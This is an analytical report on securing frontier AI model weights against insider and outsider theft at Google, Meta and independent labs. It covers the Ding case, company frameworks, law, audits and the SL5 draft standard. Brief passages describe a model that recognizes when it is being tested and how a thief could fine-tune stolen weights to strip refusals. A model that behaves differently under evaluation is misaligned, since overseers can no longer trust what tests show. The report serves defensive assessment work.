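Attaullah Baig, who worked on security at WhatsApp from 2021, sued its owner, Meta, in federal court in California in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data, including sensitive personal information, and could move or steal it without leaving an audit trail. He said that he had warned senior executives, and that Meta retaliated against him and fired him in February 2025.

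Meta rejected this. A WhatsApp spokesperson said Baig was dismissed for poor performance and then went public with "distorted claims". Meta also said that he had been one of several security managers, with more senior specialists above him, and that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, had dismissed his earlier retaliation complaint. No court appears to have ruled on whether his claims about data access are true.

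The lawsuit is about WhatsApp's user data, and even if Baig is right, Meta could guard its model weights much more tightly. But his claim suggests that an assessor could usefully ask Meta how many people can read the checkpoints of its best model without leaving a record. A company that keeps good records should be able to answer quickly.

### What Linwei Ding took

The best-documented insider case at either company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. He worked on software that helps GPUs run machine learning efficiently in Google's data centers, so he would go in the table's second row. This account of his actions comes mostly from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), whose contents were allegations when prosecutors filed it.

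Ding uploaded Google's confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. He copied text from internal documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. This helped him avoid Google's system for monitoring data leaving its network. A Google security manager testified that cutting and pasting stripped out identifying information, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

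Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the government later put the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages. The trial dealt with about 105 documents. Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories, covering the design of TPUs and of machines that hold GPUs, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card.

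None of the seven categories was model weights. The documents explained how to build and run an AI supercomputer, which someone with the chips and money could use to train their own model. Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about the models that ran on Google's platform, but prosecutors didn't accuse him of taking a model.

His method would also have worked badly for weights. As plain text, 14,000 pages come to roughly 40 megabytes. The largest Llama 3 model is 0.8 terabytes, about 20,000 times larger, which is too big to paste into a notes application. Someone stealing weights would have to move far more data, so monitoring software would have a better chance of noticing.

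### How Google found out

Prosecutors alleged that Ding was secretly building a career in China's AI industry while he was making these uploads. In June 2022 the head of a Chinese startup offered to make him chief technology officer. He spent five months in China starting in October 2022, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company there, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips.

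Google caught him because he uploaded more files to a second personal account on December 2, 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his work, and on December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier uploads. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he signed that statement.

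Ding resigned on December 26. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his activity history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Google had recorded employees' file transfers all along, but this search came 19 months after his first upload.

Google's investigators also watched video from the entrance to Ding's building. Another employee had scanned his badge there on three days in December when he was in China, to make it look as if he was at work. The employee said Ding had asked for this. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, citing the broadcaster KQED, reports that the helper was an intern. The helper evidently did a colleague a favor without needing to know about the theft, and an approver under a two-person rule might do the same.

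### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August, but the theft convictions stood. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

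On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. NDTV Profit reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge calling Ding's conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reported that the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities linked to him.

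The two sides disagreed about how many Google employees could open the documents. The indictment described the trade secrets as restricted to employees whose jobs related to them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers told the jury over 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, and that some carried no confidentiality notice.

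Both could be partly right, because some documents may have been restricted and others not. To convict, the jury had to accept that Google took reasonable measures to protect at least some of the secrets. But Ding's lawyers later argued that the jury had found only 15 of the 112 alleged trade secrets proven, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). So the verdict doesn't settle how many people could read the rest.

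The case shows that employing someone directly is a limited safeguard. Ding had signed Google's confidentiality agreement and worked there for three years before the first upload, so a background check when he was hired would probably have found nothing. The case is much weaker evidence about Gemini's weights, which Google may guard far more closely than design documents. Google has also had almost three years since then to improve its monitoring.

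### Why know-how has a longer list

People who can reach the weights need to be counted separately from people who have the know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. Ding's documents were mostly about hardware and the software around it, so only some would fit that definition, but such information spreads through a company in much the same way as algorithmic insights.

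A company can keep weights on a few secured servers and let approved programs use them there. It can't do that with a training method, which may exist as code, in a design document, in a slide deck for executives and in the heads of the people who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe several properties that make an insight harder to protect:

- It is small. Someone can explain a tuning trick in a few sentences, and workshop participants thought that some of the most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call.
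- Many people need it. Engineers have to know about a technique to build it into the training software.
- Outsiders can infer it. A model's speed and outputs may reveal something about its design.

The report lists 44 ways to steal insights, in nine categories. The 20 experts RAND consulted thought approaches that target people, such as recruiting an employee or drawing information out of one in conversation, were highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Technical controls alone don't do much to stop someone from talking too freely at a conference.

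RAND mainly recommends compartmentalization, splitting knowledge so that few people know everything. It defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. The first two consist mostly of basic security practices. ISL3 adds formal classification of documents and a program for detecting insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company might need isolated buildings and limits on its researchers' travel and communication, and RAND thinks it might need government help to reach those levels.

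Large companies have reasons to give many employees access. In 2016 Google engineers Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg wrote that all of the company's full-time engineers could see over 99% of the files in its main code repository. This lets engineers reuse each other's work and fix faults in each other's code. Google may since have restricted the parts that matter for Gemini, but an in-house lab still depends on the rest of its parent company. Google's chip designers need to know what DeepMind's next models will require, and its platform engineers need to know how the training runs use the network. This cooperation is part of the appeal of an in-house lab, but it also spreads the lab's know-how to people who never work with the weights.

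An independent lab that rents its machines has fewer colleagues to tell, but Anthropic warned its investors that a supplier may learn some of the same things.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. That person can then use it for one model after another. RAND notes that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. So letting only a few people copy the weights may be a real achievement even at a company where 160,000 people can read about the servers.

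### Does it help that they are colleagues?

The case for in-house labs is partly right that the operator's staff are safer because they work for the same company. The company chooses whom to hire, can keep checking on them, and can move someone off a sensitive job after a warning sign. Once Google suspected Ding, it could lock his laptop, read his logs, watch the entrance video and collect his devices from his home within a week. A lab that rents its machines would have to ask its supplier to do these things to the supplier's employee, and might never learn of the suspicion.

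But none of this changes what a technician or administrator can reach. If better hiring and monitoring halved each person's chance of trying in the earlier calculation, the total would fall from 9.5% to 4.9%. The two-person rule cut it to about 0.5%. To match that, hiring would have to make each person about twenty times less likely to steal. An outside operator can also adopt the two-person rule, so the larger improvement doesn't depend on who employs the staff.

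A rule requiring two approvals can be weaker when both approvers work for the same company. The approvals have to be independent, and colleagues may report to the same manager or have their accounts run by the same administrator. When two companies each control half of a task, they have different managers and separate account systems, which makes collusion harder. Few rented data centers divide the work this way, since the supplier's staff usually run everything, but an assessor should give credit to any that do.

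Google's paying customers also get protection from its staff that an in-house lab may lack. A service called Access Approval lets customers require Google's support and engineering staff to get explicit permission before accessing customer data, and a second service shows customers a log of such access. Google hasn't said whether DeepMind can refuse access to other Google staff in the same way.

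## Check the security claims when lab and operator are one company

A lab that rents its machines can use a contract to address its doubts about the operator, but an in-house lab has no supplier to bargain with. Most public information about security at Google and Meta also comes from the two companies, so an assessor has to find out which of their claims anyone else has checked.

### What a paying customer can ask for

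A lab that rents capacity can ask an operator for at least five things:

- **Contract terms.** The lab can specify which buildings may hold its weights, which subcontractors may enter, and what the operator owes if it breaks a promise.
- **Audit rights.** The lab can inspect the site, or send an auditor.
- **Attestation.** The lab's own system can check each machine's signed statement about its software before it releases the key to the weights.
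- **Breach notice.** The operator has to report a break-in within a fixed time.
- **The option to leave.** The lab can take its next contract elsewhere.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required a bank's contracts for critical computing services to include inspection and audit rights and a plan for leaving the provider. An AI lab generally has to bargain for the same terms.

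The terms also protect less than they seem to. Cloud companies don't want thousands of customers visiting their server halls, so most customers get an auditor's report instead. Contracts usually cap what the operator pays after a breach, and a lab can't undo the theft of its weights. A lab that uses a gigawatt of capacity can't move to another operator in a month. Contracts between AI labs and their suppliers are mostly private, so an assessor can't assume that any particular lab has all five protections.

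| What a renting lab can have | Nearest in-house equivalent | What the in-house lab loses |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Company policy | A promise that the operator can't waive on its own |
| Audit rights | Internal audit and security teams | Auditors who answer to somebody else |
| Attestation | The same hardware checks | A verifier outside the operator's control, unless the lab runs one |
| Breach notice | A report from a colleague | A deadline, and a penalty for missing it |
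| The option to leave | A complaint to senior management | A believable threat |

Attestation is the security check least weakened when the lab and operator are one company, because the hardware signs the same statement whoever owns it. But somebody has to decide which software is acceptable, and if one platform team runs both the machines and the verifier, it can approve its own changes. Google DeepMind could run its own verifier and hold its own keys, but Google hasn't said whether DeepMind does.

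The loss of breach notice is easy to underrate. An operator that hides a break-in from an outside customer risks a lawsuit, but a platform team that finds an embarrassing hole in its own system can just fix it, and the lab may never learn that somebody could have read its checkpoints. This can happen without bad faith, because an engineer may think the incident was too small to pass on.

### One management and all the logs

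Defenders of in-house labs reply, with good reason, that a single management can order changes and see every log. If a renting lab wants two people present whenever a technician opens a rack, it has to persuade its supplier, which may refuse or charge extra. Google's management can require the same rule at every site Google runs. Suppliers also tend to keep their logs and designs confidential, whereas Google could search its own logs within days of suspecting Linwei Ding.

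But Ding's first uploads had been in those logs for 19 months by then. Access to every log doesn't ensure that anyone checks them. The managers who could order a security measure also have to accept the delayed training runs and idle chips it causes, and no outside customer keeps asking them for it. A customer keeps asking because it wants its own weights safe and doesn't bear the whole burden.

A lab that rents its chips is also an imperfect check on security, because it is usually in a hurry and may waive an inspection to get them a month earlier. So having two companies involved provides a check on the operator but little check on the lab. The public, which would suffer if someone misused a stolen model, isn't a party to the contract. An outside assessor would therefore be useful at both kinds of lab, but in-house labs have the greater need for one.

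### What Google promises for Gemini's weights

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the nearest public equivalent to contract terms for Gemini. Version 3.1, from April 17, defines "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if Google took no precautions. Google recommends a security level for each.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Measures that the level "may include" |
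|---|---|---|
| Give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, high-impact cyberattacks, or large-scale manipulation | SL2+ | Insider risk teams, background checks, simulated attacks, incident response around the clock |
| Speed up AI development well beyond its historical rate | SL3 | The above, plus measures to stop one person getting access alone and to stop data leaving |
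| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | SL4 | The above, plus isolated weights, stronger data center security and a smaller attack surface |

SL2+ is Google's own addition to RAND's scale. It builds on SL2 by adding protection against insiders, whom SL2 leaves out, and against well-resourced non-state attackers. Google raised its recommendation for the misuse thresholds to SL2+ in this version.

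The two-person rule comes surprisingly late in the table. Google mentions preventing "unilateral access" only at SL3, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon wouldn't necessarily need the rule. Google does say its security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends.

Google also accepts some risk from states. It acknowledges that a model able to greatly assist cyberattacks might interest well-resourced state actors, but still recommends SL2+, arguing that defenders can adapt and that stronger security would slow innovation too much. It doesn't recommend SL5 at any threshold. These may be sensible choices, but Google would pay for the extra security and also decides whether it's worth the cost.

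Google's levels follow RAND's goals but not its benchmarks, the concrete measures RAND lists for each level. This lets Google replace a measure with a better one, and RAND itself warns that the benchmarks aren't a compliance regime. But an outsider can check a benchmark much more easily than a goal. For example, RAND's SL4 benchmark forbids technicians from carrying phones near the weights. An inspector can see whether they do, but can only give an opinion on whether security is "generally aligned" with SL4.

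Another clause gives Google more discretion. Once a model reaches a threshold, Google can continue if the weights have the recommended protection "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". One example it gives is security that matches what other models with similar capabilities receive. Google reasons that extra security for Gemini doesn't protect the public much if thieves can get an equally capable model from a careless company. That's fair, but it ties Google's standard to its competitors'. If every lab adopted the clause, each could call its security adequate by pointing to the others.

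In the framework, Google says it protects its models using its "common security infrastructure", so DeepMind's weights depend on the platform that the rest of the company uses. Readers of Google's infrastructure papers could only infer this. The supporting link only leads back to Google Cloud's general infrastructure overview.

Google writes that its security infrastructure "is subject to penetration testing and other kinds of assessments". In a penetration test, specialists try to break in with the owner's permission. Google doesn't name the testers, who may be its own staff.

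### What Meta promises, and when

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 7, 2026) doesn't use RAND's security levels. Meta rates each frontier model as "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical" according to how much the model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack.

Meta promises heightened access controls and protection against tampering and theft for high-risk models. For critical-risk models, it promises heightened access controls "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Strangely, this qualification appears only at the more dangerous level. Perhaps Meta wanted a limit because it expects the measures there to be drastic, but it also decides what is practicable. Below both levels, security depends on how Meta plans to deploy the model. Meta says the frontier models it releases meet "a baseline of controls" against theft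 by insiders and outsiders, but it doesn't list those controls.

Meta has also softened its response to the most dangerous models. The 2025 version of the framework required Meta to "Stop" development at the critical level. The new version replaces this with "Develop with Mitigations", which allows Meta to continue only if it judges that it has reduced the risk enough.

Meta is unusually frank about the conflict between security teams, which want few people to have access to a model's weights, and research teams, which want many. It writes that strictly limiting access to the weights of a critical model is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need to work with the model. Meta's chief AI officer approves the company's model deployments and, with the director of alignment and risk, oversees the protection of critical weights, so one person may end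 up settling the conflict. If Meta rented the data center from another company, at least the question of access for the operator's staff would come up in negotiations between the two.

### Why Muse Spark's rating depends on its weights

Meta applied the framework to Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological threats before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. The safeguards include refusing dangerous requests and watching for users who keep making them.

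A thief with the weights could get around both safeguards by training the model further until it stopped refusing, then running it where Meta can't see the requests. Meta left this out of its assessment because it assumed that users have no access to the weights. The lower rating therefore holds only while the weights stay inside the company, so it depends on Meta's security.

Meta describes that security in five short points. It keeps a central inventory of weights and looks for unregistered copies. It gives each checkpoint a sensitivity score, limits who can read or change the weights, monitors centrally for theft, and studies likely attackers. The inventory addresses RAND's warning about forgotten copies well. But the five points don't include a security level, the number of people with access, a rule about second approvals, or an outside check. Meta also doesn't say whether Muse Spark's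 weights have ever been on rented machines.

Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behavior in AI, found that Meta's Muse Spark recognized it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before. An external team found some ways around the model's refusals, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. Neither test shows how hard it would be to copy the weights.

Meta also gives some weights away, which changes what it has to protect. Nobody needs to steal Llama 3, and for a published model the remaining concern is that people download the genuine file. Meta still lists open release among its options, so an assessor should sort its models before judging the locks:

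- closed models, such as Muse Spark
- checkpoints of models that Meta hasn't released yet, or hasn't decided whether to publish
- versions without safety training

It is easy to miss the "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, which hasn't gone through alignment training and which Meta tests to see how dangerous the model can be. A thief would probably prefer that version because there is no alignment training to remove. An assessor should ask whether it gets the highest sensitivity score. Google has a similar split between Gemma, whose weights it publishes, and Gemini, whose weights it doesn't.

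### Certificates, and what they cover

Outsiders have checked a good deal of Google's security. Google Cloud is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security risks, and independent auditors test a list of its controls over several months for SOC 2 reports. These checks are better evidence than a company's own description because the auditors look at records and question staff.

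Outside audit reports are evidence only about the services and sites they cover. If auditors cover a data center where Google trains Gemini, they have probably tested its badge checks and visitor rules, which benefits DeepMind. But auditors testing how Google protects customers' data have little reason to ask who can read Gemini's checkpoints. Meta has sold far less computing than Google to companies that demand such reports, so the reports probably cover less of its infrastructure.

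NCC Group's and CENSUS's reviews of Google's confidential machines have the same limit, since neither tested a training run.

Settlements with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, have also required both parent companies to accept outside assessments of their privacy programs, Google from 2011 and Meta under an order from 2020. These assessments cover personal information, not model weights, but they show that a regulator can impose an outside assessor on a company that has no customer to insist on one. If Attaullah Baig's disputed claims about WhatsApp are right, a company can have an outside assessor and still leave a large security gap.

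### State and European law

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has since January 2026 required large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft. It also forbids materially false statements about whether they follow that framework. The April frameworks therefore have some legal force, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for Google or Meta, and a promise to do what is "adequate" is hard to break.

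SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. It does require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A theft that hurt no one could therefore go unreported, whereas a well-written contract would require an operator to tell its customer about it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but it's also mainly about publishing a framework and reporting incidents. In Illinois, a 2025 bill, HB 3506, proposed a yearly outside audit of whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol. An assessor should check what Illinois requires at the time of the assessment. An audit against a developer's own protocol is only as strict as that protocol. If Google had recorded a decision that its security was adequate,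 an auditor could confirm that Google followed its framework without visiting a data center.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering the security of training sites, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 adds detail, including protection against insiders. Google signed the code and Meta refused, but the Act applies to both. No inspection of a Google or Meta training site under the Act appears to have been made public.

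### The auditor in the White House accord

On September 29, 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg among them and notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of control:

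1. Internal controls on their models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The last two could in principle replace some of what an in-house lab loses by having no outside operator, but an assessor has to check what the auditor will examine. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which asks companies to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of their models and make sure the models don't hack other systems. The quoted commitments cover what a model might do and don't mention people stealing the weights.

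A company could still ask its auditor to include weight security, since cybersecurity is one of the areas the accord names, but nothing obliges it to. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The government's AI task force has since met the signatories and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

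The board committee may be weaker at these two companies than at others. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Google's founders together control most of them at Alphabet, so they can choose the members of a committee that might have to overrule them.

OpenAI offers an early example of how a signatory interprets the accord. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it links the work to its commitments under the accord. The four will study how OpenAI's models behave and whether its safeguards would catch misbehavior. ITPro doesn't mention protecting the weights from theft among their tasks. The assessors may also get access to checkpoints and source code, which would increase the number of people who could reach the weights.

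Apollo's terms with OpenAI are worth copying into any assessment. The blogger thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. It would be hard to call an auditor at Google or Meta independent if its terms were weaker than these.

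The federal government also reviews frontier models before release, under a voluntary framework the companies accepted in August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, and that the government reportedly keeps submitted models in high-security environments and logs access to them. The review assesses what a model can do and doesn't include an inspection of the company's data centers. If the government receives the weights, an assessor has another copy to trace.

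Public sources contain no outside verification that Google or Meta protects frontier weights at its training sites. The certificates probably cover some of the buildings, while the laws and the accord mostly deal with published promises and model behavior.

### Evidence to request

An assessor with access to the company should ask for:

- the full certification reports, with their lists of sites, to compare with the list of training sites
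- an inventory of every copy of the best model's weights, including backups and copies on rented machines, with the date of the last search for unregistered ones
- the number of people who could copy the weights alone, and the name of whoever tested that number
- the latest outside penetration test in which the testers tried to reach the weights, with its dates, its limits and the problems still open
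- the names of those who can change the list of software that machines may run, and whether they report to the lab or to the platform team
- each decision that security was "adequate", or that a stronger measure wasn't "commercially practicable", with the reasons and a signature
- the rule for telling the lab about incidents on the shared platform, and the notices from the past year

Several signs suggest that a claim rests only on the company's word:

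- It describes what a system "can" do or what a level "may include", without saying where the company applies it.
- It refers to the company's infrastructure in general and names no site, system or model.
- The supporting certificate is for a different product.
- The company doesn't name the tester, or can stop the tester from publishing bad news.
- The people who run a control are also the only ones reporting that it works.

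A claim with all of these signs may still be true, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defenses. The assessor should record the claim as the company's, with its date, until a named outsider has tested the control it describes at a site that holds the weights.

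## Compare in-house, rented and self-run training

The table compares four arrangements: Google DeepMind on Google's TPUs, Meta's lab on a campus that Meta runs, an independent lab that rents from a cloud company, and an independent lab that runs its own site. "Removed" means the lab no longer has to trust that party or system, and "kept" means it still does. In the outside checks row, "kept" is the good result because those checks are a safeguard.

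| | DeepMind on Google's TPUs | Meta on its own campus, Nvidia GPUs | Independent lab renting from a cloud | Independent lab running its own site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside operator | Removed in Google's own buildings | Removed, though investors may own the campus | Kept | Removed, if the lab's own staff run the machines |
| Accelerator supplier | Removed for firmware, but Broadcom and TSMC still help make the chip | Kept | Kept | Kept |
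| Shared platform | Kept | Kept, if Meta trains as it did for Llama 3 | Kept | Removed |
| Other tenants | Kept for other Google teams, unknown for cloud customers | Removed for now, apart from Meta's own products | Unknown, depends on the contract | Removed |
| Staff with access | Kept, number unknown | Kept, number unknown | Kept, in two companies | Kept, perhaps fewer |
| Outside checks | Unknown | Unknown | Kept, if the contract provides them | Removed, unless the lab hires an auditor |

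The self-run site has the most "removed" entries, but losing outside checks is a disadvantage. Its column also describes an ideal case. Partners will manage the data centers that Anthropic leases, so an assessor should mark Anthropic's outside operator "unknown" until the company explains who runs the machines.

Every arrangement requires trusting the staff. Google is the only one of the four that doesn't have to trust an outside company's accelerator firmware. Both in-house labs probably still have to trust the shared platform, a point missing from the argument that in-house labs need to trust less.

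Renting may be better than its column suggests, because confidential computing can reduce the number of the operator's staff a customer has to trust. Google Cloud says its confidential enclaves help to isolate a customer's work from Google's administrators. It also rents out machines that attest both the processor and the GPU, which it recommends for running and fine-tuning sensitive models. In June 2026 Google Cloud announced that it and Apple had built a platform for running Apple's AI models that meets the security goals of Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling users' AI requests. Few customers have Apple's bargaining power, and neither example involves a large training run. Still, a customer may be able to keep Google's administrators out of a rented machine, and nobody outside Google knows whether DeepMind can do the same for its training runs.

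The table also covers only training, and finished weights are often copied to other sites. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model serves users, notes that training tends to run on uniform, tightly controlled clusters. Serving users spreads the weights across rented accelerators and shared data centers in many places. An independent lab that trained at its own site but ran the finished model on three clouds would still have to trust all three. Anthropic buys most of its capacity from three cloud companies, so an assessor should check where its finished models would run before giving it much credit for a site of its own.

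### Four invented totals

Nobody has a record of thefts that could be used to estimate the risk of each arrangement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks from AI, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. (The Llama and Mistral leaks apparently came from people who already had the weights.) The yearly chances below are therefore invented, and serve only to show how the parts combine.

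Suppose a thief can get the weights through the lab's staff, the operator's staff, the software platform or the chip supplier. Call the yearly chances of compromise *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. As before, the chance of at least one compromise is one minus the product of the survival chances:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)

For the renting lab, that is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 3.5%.

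| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Lab staff | Operator staff | Platform | Chip supplier | At least one compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| In-house | 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Self-run, experienced crew | 1% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Self-run, inexperienced crew | 1% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 3.8% |

The in-house lab gets a lower figure for operator staff because its parent company can choose and monitor them. The platform figure is lower for the self-run lab because a single-purpose system can leave out a lot of software.

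Small changes in these estimates can change the order. The self-run site becomes riskier than the in-house lab once the chance that its crew is compromised passes about 1.2%, and riskier than renting at about 1.7%. If designing its own chip cut Google's supplier risk from 0.5% to 0.3%, the in-house total would be 2.8%, the same as the self-run total. The lab's own staff and the chip supplier together add about 1.5 percentage points in every row, so much of the risk doesn't depend on who runs the data center.

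### Shared causes

Multiplying the survival chances is correct only if the parts fail independently. In an in-house lab, the researchers, the operator's staff and the platform may all depend on one company login system. The stolen Microsoft key showed how far one failure in such a system can spread.

Suppose a break-in at the login system accounts for 0.4 percentage points of each of those three in-house figures. The formula then counts the same break-in three times, and counting it once lowers the in-house total from 3.0% to 2.2%. This reduction may not be an advantage for in-house labs, because sharing the login system may have raised all three figures in the first place.

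An attacker's interest can also make several parts fail together. Suppose a powerful state targets a lab in one year out of fifty, each of four parts then has a 50% chance of failing, and nothing fails in other years. Each part still has an average yearly chance of 1%, so the formula gives 3.9%, but the true chance is 1.88% because the failures cluster in the same year. Removing one part would lower the formula's answer by a quarter, to 3.0%, but the true chance would fall only to 1.75%. A shorter list therefore helps much less against an attacker who can break most of what is on it.

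A lab worried about such an attacker would gain more from a safeguard that works no matter which part has failed. If it stopped half of all thefts, the renting lab's total would fall to 1.7%, below every figure in the table.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards of this kind for SL5, RAND's highest security level. Version 0.1, published in March, is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit cross-industry group that wants AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Contributors included OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief, and former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, though contributing did not imply endorsement.

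The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It adds to an existing US government catalog of security controls, so a lab that followed only the draft would miss most of what SL5 requires. It is mainly meant for a lab that is close to fully automating its own AI research. Such a lab would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and could afford to cut the model off from the internet.

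No lab has reached SL5 yet. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that hosts the SL5 taskforce, acknowledges on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of SL5. It expects that, without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before labs reach that level. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated informally that most leading labs were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. All four arrangements would therefore fail the draft today, and an assessor can only compare how far each is from meeting it.

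### Cutting the network

Thiergart and colleagues want the protected models developed, trained and used internally on an SL5 Network that has no connection to any outside network. It can include several data centers and researchers' offices in a city, as long as each meets the same physical standards. Traffic between sites is encrypted twice, by devices from two different companies, so that a flaw in one company's device doesn't expose it.

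Google Cloud says its services are protected mainly by checking identities, not by dividing up the internal network. Machines, services and employees all share one global identity system. This works well for a company whose products have to reach billions of people. Google could keep checking identities inside an isolated network, but that network would need its own scheduler, key service and identity system, or a strictly controlled way to use the shared ones.

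Google has some experience with isolated networks, since it sells governments a version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud, that can run without an internet connection. Meta has some too, from its Research SuperCluster, but it moved to shared clusters for Llama 3 to improve reliability, so using an isolated network may make its training less reliable.

A lab that runs its own site can build an isolated network from the start, but a lab that rents needs its supplier to build one. Cloud companies usually manage their machines remotely through a network that serves many customers.

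### Weight enclaves

Inside the SL5 Network, Thiergart and colleagues put the weights in smaller areas called Weight Enclaves. Anything that needs direct access to the weights, including training, fine-tuning and running the model, happens there. Everything else stays outside, including most research experiments. An enclave has four main restrictions:

- It occupies a single physical facility.
- It runs only the software it needs, and only after someone has tested and signed that software.
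- Nobody can write and run code interactively inside it.
- Hardware limits how much data can leave it per second.

The last restriction, a cap on the rate of outgoing data, is the safeguard that works whichever part has failed. A thief who has taken over the enclave's software still has to get the weights out, and the weights are large. The draft doesn't set a figure for the cap, but at 100 kilobytes per second, for example, copying out the largest Llama 3 model, at 0.8 terabytes, would take about 93 days. Compressing it to a quarter of its size would cut that to about 23 days, which might be too fast, but at 10 kilobytes per second even the compressed version would take more than seven months. The model's written answers are much smaller. A hundred kilobytes per second is roughly 25,000 tokens per second, which is plenty for a research staff but far too little for a product with hundreds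 of millions of users.

The safeguard depends on the weights being much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the draft relies on physical security for that.

Google would have the most trouble with the single-facility rule. It trained Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 across several data centers, where groups of TPUs constantly exchanged updates. Google Cloud now advertises training clusters of more than a million TPUs, which may not fit in one facility. Under the draft, enclaves can't connect to one another directly over a network, and transfers above the limit must go on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training across several sites infeasible. They speculate about a method that exchanges updates once a day by disk, and list the problem as an open question.

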